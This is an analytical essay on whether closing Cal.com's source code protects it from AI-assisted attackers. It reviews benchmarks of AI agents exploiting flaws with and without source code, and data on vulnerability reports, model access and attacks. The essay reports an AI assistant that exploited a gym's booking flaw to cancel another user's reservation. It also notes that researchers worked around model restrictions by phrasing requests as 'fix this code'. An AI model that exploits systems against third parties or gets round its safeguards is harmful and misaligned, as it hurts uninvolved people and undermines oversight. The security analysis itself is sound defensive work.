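In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test at University College London, but on tiny programs. They wrote ten web applications in Python and ten network services in C, none longer than 44 lines, and put one flaw in each. Three models, organized into teams in five ways, made 600 attempts, half with the source code. The models found and exploited the flaw in 67.0% of attempts with the source code and 32.7% without it.

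The average combines very different results for the two kinds of program. Success rose from 61% to 88% on the web applications and from 5% to 46% on the C services. The second increase, nearly tenfold, is the closest result in these tests to the larger Hex figure. But the web result is the better guide to Cal.com, because a web application gives an outside agent pages, forms and error messages to work with, while the C services gave it little more than a network port to send data to.

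At those success rates, an attacker would need about 1.1 attempts per web flaw with the source and 1.6 without it. Across all 20 programs in the study, a successful attempt typically took 88 seconds with the source and 115 without. Neither difference is close to fivefold, although probing a program the size of Cal.com from the outside might take much longer.

An attacker without the source code can partly compensate by trying more often. A single agent succeeded in 68% of attempts with the source and 33% without it. When David and Gervais ran three agents separately and kept the best result, success without the source rose to 53%, closing more than half of the gap.

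Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, tested an AI system on 40 critical flaws in real web applications. In up to five runs per flaw, it exploited 12 with the source code and 4 without it. But when they gave it the source, they also told it what type of flaw to look for and which lines of code to examine. An attacker who downloads a public repository doesn't get these directions. The system used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

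Escape's *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark* found that access to source code increased the total number of flaws found but not the number of high-severity ones. Escape tested Cascade, an AI testing system it sells, on two real open source applications. In the photo gallery Photoview, Cascade found 12 flaws without the source code and 28 with it. In the feedback tool Fider, it found 26 without and 28 with. The number of high-severity findings was the same either way, at seven for Photoview and four for Fider.

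If that result held generally, closing a repository would mostly hide flaws that attackers care less about. But Escape chose the applications, checked its own product's findings and assigned the severities. It also wrote that Cascade had missed no high-severity flaws when testing without the source. Yet on a third application, which Escape had built for the test, Cascade found 14 high-severity flaws without the source and 15 with it.

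None of these tests included a security team that watched for suspicious requests and blocked them. *Baselines Before Architecture* lists such defenses among the things benchmarks leave out. These defenses would probably most hinder agents that lack the source code, because those agents depend on the live service.

The benefit of hiding the code also depends on how many flaws the program has. Yang and colleagues found average rates of 11% per flaw without the source and 18% with it, but an attacker usually needs only one flaw, and the chance of finding at least one rises with the number in the program.

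| Flaws in the program | Chance of finding at least one without source | With source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 69% | 86% |
| 30 | 97% | Over 99% |

This calculation assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find and unrelated to each other, which isn't true of real flaws. It still suggests that hiding the code makes little difference while a program has many flaws an agent could find. If only one is left, hiding the code cuts the attacker's chance of finding it by about two-fifths.

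### Which flaws are harder to find from outside

David and Gervais built ten web applications, and the agents made 15 attempts at each with the source code and 15 without it. This allows a direct comparison by type of flaw.

| Flaw | Successes without source (of 15) | With source (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Server fails to verify the signature on a login token | 6 | 15 |
| Imported XML file can make the server disclose data | 7 | 15 |
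| Cross-site scripting | 9 | 15 |
| Missing permission check in a data query | 3 | 8 |
| User input runs as a system command | 10 | 15 |
| User input runs as part of a page template | 11 | 15 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 5 | 8 |
| Changing an identifier opens another user's account data | 10 | 11 |
| SQL injection (user input alters a database query) | 15 | 15 |
| Path traversal (user input selects a forbidden file) | 15 | 15 |

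The gap is largest for the login token. A server that skips the signature check behaves like a correct one until somebody sends a forged token, but a reader of the code can see that the check is missing. Identifiers, by contrast, often appear in the address or the request, so an agent will try changing them without having read any code. SQL injection and path traversal are well-known flaws with standard tests, and the agents found them every time.

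Each row is based on a single program of a few dozen lines, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere. The results of Sajadi and colleagues add one more type, flaws that make the server send requests for an attacker. Their system exploited four of these and needed both the source and the hints each time. It exploited four other flaws from outside, three of which gave access to a database.

Cal.com's own login flaw does not fit neatly into these types. GCVE classes it partly as a bypass through a user-controlled identifier. The account-data flaw in the table belongs to the same class, and source code hardly helped there. But in Cal.com's case the identifier was an email address that an attacker supplied when updating their own login session. Someone reading the code could see that the server accepted an email address there, which an outside tester would have had to guess.

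### Installed programs and hosted services

Most of what Anthropic published about Mythos concerns programs whose source code the model could read. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost up to $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but the total is the fairer measure because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, including one that was 16 years old.

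Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic did not publish how often Mythos wrongly reported a flaw in its unfiltered output. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much expert time it takes to find flaws with the model. The essay also predicts that models like Mythos will do best on software that resembles their training data, such as large open source projects and popular web frameworks.

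Carlini and colleagues also tested closed source software. They gave Mythos the compiled program that a company ships to its users, and the model wrote a plausible reconstruction of the source code. They then gave it both the reconstruction and the original program and had it search for flaws as before. Mythos found ways to crash servers remotely, flaws that gave full control of smartphones, and combinations of flaws that let an ordinary user take over a desktop computer. The team worked offline. They gave no details because the makers had not yet fixed the flaws.

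These results show that a company can't rely on hiding the source of a program it distributes. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) measured how much having the source of such a program helps an AI attacker. Five agents attacked 13 Android apps, some through a malicious app on the same phone and some remotely. They had either the source or only the installed app, whose code was scrambled to make it hard to read.

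The agents succeeded in 28.8% of cases with only the app and 32.8% with the source as well. The number of distinct flaws they found rose proportionally more, from 12 to 17, which is about the same increase as in the Johns Hopkins test (from 41 to 58). The advantage of having the installed program is therefore less clear than it appears from the success rates alone. The two Claude agents, whose success rates did not change, also refused many of the tasks.

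A hosted service reveals less to an attacker than an installed program does. Someone who installs a program has all its instructions, even if they are hard to read, and can follow any path through them. A visitor to a hosted service gets only the code that runs in the browser and the server's replies, each of which shows the result of one request. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the server program from those replies, because two different programs could give the same replies to every request made so far.

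If a flaw appears only when ten yes-or-no conditions have particular values, such as whether the user belongs to an organization and whether an invitation is still open, there are 1,024 possible combinations. An outside tester may need luck or a good guess to hit the right one, while someone with the code can read the conditions directly. The account takeover that Gecko Security found in Cal.com depended on conditions like these, but fewer than ten.

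Many of Cal.com's critics overlooked the difference. One Hacker News commenter wrote that "Assembly is still source code", assembly being a readable form of a compiled program's instructions. Like Saffron's point about compiled programs, this argument works only against a company that ships its software to users.

Strix avoided this mistake by basing its argument on agents that test live services, but it overstated its case when it wrote that such an AI "does not care if your repo is private". Agents without the source do find serious flaws, but in the Johns Hopkins test they missed about a third of those found by all the agents combined.

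Anthropic's report on Mythos describes no comparable test of a hosted service from outside. The security company Penligent noted that testing a model with the code and a running program measures something different from testing it on an internet service whose behavior is all it can observe. Anthropic's later benchmarks don't measure attacks on a hosted service from outside either. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Mythos gained full control in 21 of 41 cases involving V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, after testers gave it both the vulnerable program and the patch that fixed the flaw.

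XBOW (2026) tested Mythos on live applications as well as on source code. According to *Claude Mythos AI Tops Rivals On Code Audits*, a news report on the results, Mythos missed 42% fewer known flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source. If both figures compare Mythos with the same Opus result, for every 100 flaws Opus missed, Mythos would miss 58 without the source and 45 with it. But if Opus also had the source in the second comparison, the figures do not measure how much the source helped.

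Mythos was less reliable when it had only the source code and no live application. SecurityWeek reports that XBOW similarly found the model extremely strong at auditing code but weaker at confirming that an exploit worked. With open source software, an attacker can both read the code and run a private copy to test suspected vulnerabilities.

Cal.com's private repository takes both away for new server code, but outsiders still receive some of the product. In one of the Johns Hopkins tests, GPT-5.4 used the JavaScript that an application sends to browsers to work out how to call the server, but it did not find the flaw. If an enterprise customer with access to the private repository leaked a copy, an attacker could search it as easily as when the code was public.

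## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from public code

Public source code helps both attackers and honest researchers. Cal.com's founders and their critics agree on this but disagree about which group gains more.

### A race to find one flaw

In a simple model, attackers and defenders are both looking for the same flaw in a program. Attackers find it at a rate of *a* per year, so a rate of 1 means they would take a year on average if nobody fixed it first. Defenders, meaning the company's staff and any outsiders who report flaws to them, find and fix it at a rate of *d* per year. If both sides search steadily and succeed at random times, the probability that attackers find the flaw before defenders fix it is a/(a+d).

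The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | a | d | Chance that attackers come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed code | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Public code, no outside help | 1.2 | 4 | 23% |
| Public code with outside help | 1.2 | 6 | 17% |
| Public code with outside help, but attackers gain much more | 5 | 6 | 45% |

Publishing makes the program safer only if it speeds up defenders by a larger factor than attackers. In the third row, defenders become 50% faster and attackers 20% faster, so the risk falls. The last row uses the low end of Hex Security's estimate, and outside help is far too small to offset the attackers' gain. In the tests on real web applications, agents with the code found roughly 50% more flaws. If *a* rises by that much, to 1.5, *d* must reach 6 just to bring the risk back to the 20% of closed code.

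The answer therefore depends on how many flaws outsiders find. Suppose closing the code would end all outside reports and leave the staff working as before. If public code makes attackers 1.5 times as fast, then for defenders to gain more from it, outsiders must report more than 2 flaws for every 4 the staff find, or more than a third of the total.

| How much faster the code makes attackers | Share of defenders' finds that must come from outsiders |
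|---|---|
| 1.2 times | More than 17% |
| 1.5 times | More than 33% |
| 2 times | More than 50% |
| 5 times | More than 80% |
| 10 times | More than 90% |

Some researchers would still test a closed service from outside, so in practice the share must be somewhat larger than this for openness to be a net benefit.

The model covers a single flaw, but real programs have many. In a program with 30 unrelated flaws, attackers would be first to find about six if the code were closed and about five if it were public with outside help. Either way, they would almost certainly be first to find at least one. The model also treats finding and fixing as a single step, counts trivial and serious flaws the same, and leaves out the new flaws that arrive with new code. It assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, although both may use the same AI tools. The race in the model ends when the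 maker fixes the flaw, but self-hosters stay exposed until they install the fix.

### What a company can find by itself

In a post for Discourse, Saffron explains how the company scans its forum software. An AI agent looks for vulnerabilities separately in each of hundreds of controllers, the pieces of code that each handle one kind of request. To check each suspected flaw, an agent starts a full working copy of Discourse in a container and tries to write a test that fails because of the flaw. For example, the test might log in as an ordinary user, request someone else's private message, and fail if the program hands it over. A suspected flaw goes to a person only if the agent can produce such a test. The process also produces a draft fix, which should make the test pass.

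The test filters out many false alarms, but someone still has to decide whether the behavior it shows is forbidden, which is often the hard part with logic flaws.

A scan of Discourse's full code would cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's retail prices. Discourse pays around $50 because it uses a $200-a-month subscription, which Saffron describes as heavily subsidized. A year earlier, Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on scans by outside firms, and Saffron considers the new scans significantly better. If a scan of Cal.com's code also cost $2,000, monthly scans would cost $24,000 a year, about 0.25% of Sacra's estimate of Cal.com's revenue.

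*LLMs and the kernel security process* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026), a set of slides on AI and Linux, gives another example. Someone the slides do not name ran AI agents on 200 targets for three days and got 108 verified critical findings. The work cost $10,000, or less than $100 per finding.

A company could run all these scans on private code, including the ones behind the 50 fixes in Discourse's monthly release. Cheap scanning also weakens the traditional case for openness. Free review by strangers was hard to replace when a professional review cost tens of thousands of dollars, but a company can now buy much of that review for the price of a laptop. Outsiders will keep their share of the work only if they adopt the new tools as quickly as the company's staff do.

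### What outsiders add

Neither Discourse nor Cal.com has published a figure for how many of its flaws outsiders find. The "hundreds" of outside developers Saffron credits with security patches contributed them over 13 years, so that number is weak evidence of the current rate.

The best numbers come from curl, the download tool. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (May 2026) that the project was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. About 15 to 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). At that rate, one report a day would lead to more than 50 confirmed vulnerabilities a year. Curl's security team is small and spends most of its time checking outside reports, so outsiders probably find well over a third of curl's flaws.

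Companies also volunteer to look for bugs in public code. AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including fixes for perhaps a dozen published vulnerabilities. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg reported that this produced 22 issues, one of which the team had confirmed as a vulnerability (*Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*, 2026).

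Curl is unusually attractive to people who offer this kind of help, because billions of devices contain it and a security firm that finds a flaw there gets noticed. The same goes for PHP, the language behind WordPress and Drupal. In August, researchers at Wiz used two commercial AI models to find a PHP flaw that let anyone run their own code on a server without logging in. Far fewer people have a reason to study a scheduling program such as Cal.com.

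A closer comparison is Datasette, a small open source program for publishing databases on the web. In *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*, Willison (2026) describes how an outsider, Sevban Dönmez, reported some security issues in September. Willison and another developer, Alex Garcia, then audited the program with three AI models, which helped them find some very subtle bugs, and spent almost a week on the fixes. Dönmez's reports prompted the audit, so he contributed more than the flaws he found himself. But the developers could have run the same audit without him, and they now plan to make such audits routine.

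Cal.com's record is mixed too. Jaydns, Gecko and Strix all reported flaws in the months before the announcement, including some of the highest severity. Nobody outside the company knows how many flaws its six scanners and human testers found in the same period. If they found fewer than twice as many as those outsiders, the outsiders' share of the total would exceed a third.

The number of bugs found also grows more slowly than the number of people helping. In a message quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the creator of Linux complained in May of "enormous duplication" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. The kernel's documentation now includes a warning that several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. If ten people run the same model on the same code, they may find few more bugs than one person would.

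When people using the same AI model find the same flaw, a criminal using that model will probably find it at about the same time, so whoever starts first has a large advantage. Heavy overlap is also somewhat reassuring, because it means that today's tools have already found much of what they can, by the same reasoning ecologists use when they estimate a fish population from how many tagged fish they catch again. Cal.com doesn't have this reassurance, because its scanners "all find different things".

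### The work of checking and fixing

A vulnerability report makes people safer only after someone has checked it and fixed the flaw, and maintainers of public code are struggling to keep up. Stenberg wrote in May that he spent almost all his days on security reports and was working longer hours than ever. The reports were detailed and mostly worth reading, so they took longer to deal with than the obvious junk of the previous year.

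Even strong models are wrong fairly often. A Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about documented behavior, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Kroah-Hartman puts the error rate of the best models at about a quarter.

Other projects have seen similar increases.

| Project | Before | In 2026 |
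|---|---|---|
| curl | Less than a quarter as many reports in 2024 | More than one report a day |
| Linux kernel security list | 2 to 3 reports a week around 2024 | 5 to 10 a day |
| rclone, a file-copying program | About 20 reports in ten years | More than 40 in one month |

The kernel figures come from Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the networking program HAProxy, whom Willison quoted in April. Tarreau wrote that most of the reports were now correct and that the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them. Rclone's maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, estimated that about 75% of the reports he received contained something worth looking at.

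The effect on Linux is visible in its releases, where the number of published vulnerabilities fixed in each one rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). Most are minor and many are in old or obscure driver code, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), so the increase does not mean the kernel is four times as dangerous. Finding and fixing them still leaves attackers fewer vulnerabilities to exploit.

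Kroah-Hartman uses AI both to find vulnerabilities and to fix them. His slides give a one-line command that tells a model to find the most serious vulnerability in some code, and another that tells it to "Fix this code". The kernel's security team now asks people who report a flaw to include a first attempt at a fix and to copy in the maintainers of the affected code. It has also started documenting which kinds of attack the kernel is supposed to resist, and has funding for a full-time developer to help.

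Some projects have instead cut back on the vulnerability reports they take in. Discourse paused its cash rewards, and curl refused all reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency occurred, although he admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from the break. In October curl prepared to fix 22 vulnerabilities in a single release, which it brought forward by a few weeks because one of them was serious. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, released its yearly version two months late, mainly because of the flood of reports.

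In *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, Chaliasos (2026) argues against closing bug bounty programs because they sometimes uncover a flaw that every other defense missed. He recommends using AI to sort the reports submitted to them. His firm, ZK Security, sells audits and an AI auditing tool.

Outside help can leave customers worse off if it brings in more reports than the company can handle. The race model can illustrate this if *d* is the rate at which defenders find the flaw, and fixing it then takes another month on average. With the same invented rates as before, attackers now come first 26% of the time with closed code and 24% with public code and outside help. If the outside reports overwhelm the staff and fixes take two months, the figure for public code rises to 31%.

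Delays of that length happen. Wiz reported its findings to PHP on August 24. PHP acknowledged them four weeks later and released a fix on October 21, 58 days after the report. News of the flaws had leaked the day before, and exploits were already circulating when the fix came out. For a company of 44 people that wants to be "a scheduling company", the risk of a slow fix is a better argument for closing the code than the number of hackers who might read it.

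Public fixes also give attackers hints that they would not get from a private repository. In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, shared a security patch for discussion. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving attempts to exploit the same kind of flaw, which suggests that automated tools were watching the public repositories. Discussing a patch normally takes a few days, and he would have thought it reasonable to publish a release a week or two later. He confirmed with his own AI agents that a slight hint about a bug can be enough to find it.

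A company with private code can update its service before anyone outside sees the fix. The tests of how much source code helps an AI agent did not measure this advantage, because they gave the agents one fixed version of each program. An open source company can get nearly the same advantage by preparing the fix in private, updating its own servers and then publishing the change. Willison and Garcia worked on Datasette's fixes in a private repository, and Discourse can update all the communities it hosts within hours. This protects hosted customers, but self-hosters can't install the fix until it is published, when attackers can read it too.

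Kroah-Hartman's figures suggest that defenders have little time. He puts the average time before attackers exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. He does not define the starting point, but minus 7 presumably means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the flaw or its fix became public. Such averages normally cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they can't show how often defenders fixed a flaw before anyone exploited it.

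### Who can use the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic controlled access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing. Its partners included Google, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also had access. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open source security organizations.

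Cal.com was too small to be an obvious candidate for access, but open source maintainers could apply through a separate Anthropic program, and the Linux Foundation offered access to some of them, including Stenberg. Saffron notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also give subscriptions to many open source companies and contributors. Publishing code can therefore bring a project subsidized tools as well as volunteers. Pumfleet did not say whether Cal.com had applied for any of this support before it closed its code.

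The route was slow, however. Stenberg signed a contract and waited for weeks, and in the end someone else with access ran the scan for him. He concluded that Mythos was not noticeably better at finding flaws than the tools curl had already used. That suggests Pumfleet missed less than he feared, but the evidence is limited because other AI tools had already gone over curl's code several times and the easier flaws were gone.

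Access became less certain for a while in June. According to ICAEW, the British accountancy body, the US government effectively barred Anthropic from offering its new model to users outside the country, and the company withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos. The dispute arose because researchers had got the models to help test security flaws by asking them to "fix this code". The security specialist Kate Moussouris objected that defenders need this ability and that removing it would make a model worse at repairing software.

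Defenders have more options now. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply to an expanded Anthropic program with three levels of access. Every level includes the company's most capable models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block security work. Cal.com's engineers could apply whether their code is public or private.

Attackers who can't pass such checks can download a model instead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Built-in safeguards offer little protection. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, pointed out in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who run a model on their own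 machines can get around its safeguards.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, is close to what Pumfleet warned about in Vancouver. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its developer, Z.ai, held the model back for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, then released it under the MIT license. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a separate test of building exploits, it trailed Mythos 5 by 54.4% to 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

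Anthropic compared GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, with Mythos Preview, the restricted model that had alarmed Pumfleet. On 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. A downloadable model had therefore almost caught up with the restricted one within six months of the April announcement.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe complained that attackers were getting near-frontier models while defenders could not use Mythos. This objection was stronger before October. Defenders can also use the downloadable models, and Kroah-Hartman advises companies to run them on their own machines. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3 helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open source projects, including Linux.

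Downloadable models make public code riskier in one respect. An attacker can run one on a private computer to search a copied repository without the AI company or the code's owner noticing.

### Attacks in 2026

For most of the year, the surge in flaws found did not lead to a comparable surge in attacks. In September, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to help attackers first. His reasoning, summarized in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), is that an attacker's tool can detect immediately whether an exploit has worked, while a defender's tool often has no clear sign of success. A mistaken fix can also bring down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve fixes. Discourse's failing tests provide a clear sign of success when finding flaws, but they don't remove the risk of a bad fix.

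At that point software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and officials had not seen a matching rise in attacks. The same was true in early November, when the NCSC's chief executive noted that Linux alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

But three weeks later, on November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap downloadable models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything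 it had seen, and that the tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect.

This supports Pumfleet's claim that attacks are becoming cheaper and more common, but it offers little evidence about open source. The agency's examples were "a forgotten key or an unprotected API". An attacker may find a forgotten key in a public repository, but also in the code that a website sends to browsers. They can find an unprotected API by sending it requests.

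In August, an AI assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 was trying to help a user who was fourth on a waiting list at an Australian gym. It discovered that the gym's booking website did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it cancelled the one at the top of the list. Nothing in the assistant's account suggests that it had read the website's source code. Gecko had found much the same flaw in Cal.com, where any logged-in user could delete any booking.

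AI-run attacks can also fail in ways that a competent criminal would avoid. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack, uncovered by the security firm Sysdig, in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds and carried on. But the ransom note's payment address may have been invented, and the agent encrypted the data in a way that did not allow recovery, which gives victims little reason to pay.

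Broader statistics do not separate public from private code either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual study, in which attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The 31% would include flaws in private programs, open source libraries and unpatched office routers.

The closest evidence on public code comes from cryptocurrency. Anyone can inspect programs on public blockchains, at least in compiled form, and a flaw in one can be worth millions. Chaliasos cites a count of 16 thefts in January 2026, about 40 a month in the spring and a record 50 in August. Losses in August were about half those of July, so attackers were hitting more targets but smaller ones. He thinks specialized projects used to be safe because few people could understand their code and an attack was not worth weeks of expert work. Pumfleet says the same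 about Cal.com.

Cryptocurrency projects are an imperfect comparison for Cal.com. A thief can take cryptocurrency within seconds and spend it, while stolen calendar data has to be sold or used for blackmail. Blockchain programs are also often hard to change after release, so their developers may be unable to fix a flaw even if they find it before attackers do. Cal.com can update its service in hours, so outside reports of flaws are much more useful to it than to a project that can't fix them.

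## Whether closing helps after five years of publication

Cal.com could not take back the code it had published. Thousands of copies already existed, and anyone can still download Cal.diy with its full history. Closing the repository therefore hides only the parts of the hosted program that differ from this public code.

### What old copies still reveal

An old copy of the code shows an attacker how the program is organized. The *Cal.diy* README gives the location of the file that defines the database. That file shows what the program stores and how the records connect, so an attacker who wants other people's bookings knows which identifiers to try changing in a request. The README also says that a browser defense against planted scripts is strict only on the login page. The hosted site sends its own settings for this defense to every visitor's browser, so an attacker can easily check whether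 they match the README's description.

Cal.com still publishes many of the addresses its server answers, because customers' programs need them. For example, its documentation page *Conferencing app OAuth callback* gives the address where a video service sends users after they connect their account. The current code that handles requests to that address is private, but an old copy shows how it used to work.

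Past fixes also help attackers, because programmers often make the same mistake in several places. INCIBE links to the public change that fixed a scripting flaw in version 4.7.16. The booking page had displayed a question's label without removing any code that a user had put in it. An attacker could look for other places where the program doesn't remove code from users' text. There was at least one, because the critical flaw published in August let a user plant code through the tracking ID for an analytics service.

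Some of this knowledge stays accurate longer than the rest. A single edit can make the details of a function outdated, but changing the database means converting customers' data, and changing the public addresses means breaking their software. Flaws can also last a long time. The August flaw survived more than 500 releases, according to OSV's list.

Closing the code should therefore help more as the private program changes. Suppose the hosted program has five flaws, and an AI agent has an 18% chance of finding each one with the code and an 11% chance without it. Those were the average rates in the Johns Hopkins tests on real web applications.

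| Where the five flaws are | Chance that the agent finds at least one |
|---|---|
| All in code the agent can read | 63% |
| Four in code the agent can read, one in private code | 60% |
| Two in code the agent can read, three in private code | 53% |
| All in private code | 44% |

The calculation treats the flaws as equally hard to find and leaves out the help the company loses from honest researchers. If Cal.com replaced 30% of the remaining shared code each year, 70% would be left after one year and about a third after three. Most of the benefit would then come years after the decision, unless the company had already rewritten much of the program.

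### How far the hosted program had diverged

Pumfleet wrote in Cal.com's announcement that the production code had "significantly diverged" from the public code, with major rewrites of authentication and data handling. Rewriting these parts was sensible, since the serious flaws of January were in the login, the signup page and the permission checks on bookings. It's FOSS called the public and production versions "two fairly different things", but it relied on the company's statement and did not test this itself.

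If the statement is true, Cal.com had stopped publishing some of its most sensitive code before it announced the change. In that case, the change hid less code than most readers assumed, and mainly meant that the company would never have to publish the rewrites.

Other evidence suggests the two versions had a lot in common until shortly before the split. The flaws Underhill reported in late January affected the hosted service, and self-hosters also had to update to fix them. So the rewrites must have either come after those flaws or carried them over.

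Williams also writes that engineers sometimes "cherry-picked" security fixes, copying a change directly from one repository to the other. This usually works only where the surrounding code is similar. One copied fix, in data handling, stopped users from changing an identifier to reach other people's records. Cal.com may have rewritten whole systems and still shared most of its code with the public version, but it has given no figures.

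Outsiders can partly check whether Cal.com still shares code with Cal.diy. They can run Cal.diy on their own computer and send the same unusual request to it and to the test site that Cal.com provides for researchers. If both mishandle it in the same way, they probably share the code involved. A different response is harder to interpret, because Cal.com might have rewritten the code, fixed the flaw or blocked the request with a firewall.

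Outsiders cannot measure how much of the server code is new, or tell whether the rewrites removed more flaws than they added. Customers who self-host the enterprise edition can read the private code, but none has published a comparison with the earlier public code.

### Rewritten, shared and new code

Suppose an attacker studies an old copy of the code and finds another login flaw like the one that became public in January. If Cal.com's rewrite removed the flaw, the attack fails on the hosted service, and it would fail even if the new code were public. But a rewrite can keep a design mistake. The old login trusted an email address that the user supplied, and if the engineers had kept that assumption, an attacker could still learn from the old copy what to try.

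Closing the source does little to protect customers from flaws in code that the hosted service still shares with the open version, Cal.diy. An attacker can search Cal.diy on their own computer and send the hosted service only the finished exploit, so Cal.com has little chance to notice the search. Honest researchers can read the shared code too, so the company still gets some outside help if their reports reach it.

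Making Cal.com's own code private does not hide flaws in components that other developers wrote, such as Next.js, and old copies of the code show which components the program used.

The features that Cal.com removed from Cal.diy are also shared code, though less obviously. On July 22, OSV's *CVE-2026-16624* (2026) described a flaw in webhooks, the automatic messages a program sends to a chosen address when something happens. Any logged-in user could add a webhook to someone else's team and receive its booking data, including email addresses, guests' answers and sometimes video call passwords. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-16624* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 and notes that a demonstration exists.

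OSV lists only versions before 6.2.0 as affected, so Cal.com had probably fixed the flaw by early March, before the split. The teams feature now exists only in the private product, but its old code is still in the public history. An attacker can search that code for similar flaws that may remain in the hosted service. Volunteers have less reason to search it, because Cal.diy no longer has the feature.

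Closing helps most with flaws in new private code. If Cal.com adds a feature and forgets a permission check, an attacker who can't read the source has to discover the right address and work out what to send. But outside researchers face the same obstacle, so Cal.com's own staff, scanners and hired testers have to do nearly all the checking of this code, which has had the least review.

### When a fix in one version exposes the other

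Keeping two related versions adds a risk. When the maintainers of Cal.diy publish a security fix, anyone can see which lines were wrong. If the hosted program has the same lines, an attacker can work out an exploit from the fix and use it until Cal.com makes the same change. Working out the exploit can take only minutes, as the attempted attacks on the OCaml maintainer's website showed.

Outsiders cannot see a fix in the private version, so it does not expose Cal.diy in this way. But unless Cal.com also releases the fix for Cal.diy, self-hosters are left with a flaw that the company already knows about.

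Cal.com can still update the hosted service before a fix becomes public, but only if Cal.diy's maintainers warn the company before they publish anything. The company also has to tell them about its own fixes. This coordination was easier before the split, when the company's engineers maintained both repositories.

The July redirect flaw shows how coordination can fail, since both the report and the proposed fix were public. After a user connected a video service, the program relied on an unsigned value called "state", which an attacker could alter to send the user to another site. According to Williams, the engineers had added signatures to protect this kind of exchange before the split, but they evidently missed at least one place in the public code.

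Cal.com's documentation lists "state" as a required value for the hosted service's equivalent address. Anyone who read the public report could therefore have tested the service with a single altered link. Nobody has published a result, so it is unclear whether the service had the flaw.

The August scripting flaw raises the same question. VulnCheck's *Cal.com Cal.diy 6.2.0 Stored XSS via BookingPageTagManager Analytics Tracking ID* credits Ashton Richards with the discovery and lists only the self-hosted edition as affected. The flaw is so old that the hosted service very probably had it at some point. It would be more dangerous there, because anyone can open an account and create a booking page. Cal.com may have removed the flaw in a rewrite or fixed it without telling anyone, or the hosted service may still have it.

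There is no public evidence that the company and Cal.diy's maintainers have kept exchanging fixes since April. Outsiders can't see whether a public fix has reached the private repository. A fix from the private repository would be visible in Cal.diy, but it might look like any other change.

### The hosted service's record since April

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a breach of the hosted Cal.com since the announcement or published an independent security test of it. The *Cal.com status page* lists nine incidents between April 15 and mid-November, and the company attributed them to technical faults, its own errors or problems at suppliers. After an API outage on August 31, the company wrote that "no customer data was exposed". In October, a mistake during an update damaged the main database, and the company restored the data.

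The status page is a poor guide to security, though. Its only entry for January 2026 concerns a slow database, but two sets of serious flaws became public that month. The company also can't report problems it doesn't notice. In July, a database fault went undetected for a time because the program returned the errors as "not found" replies, which hid them in the logs.

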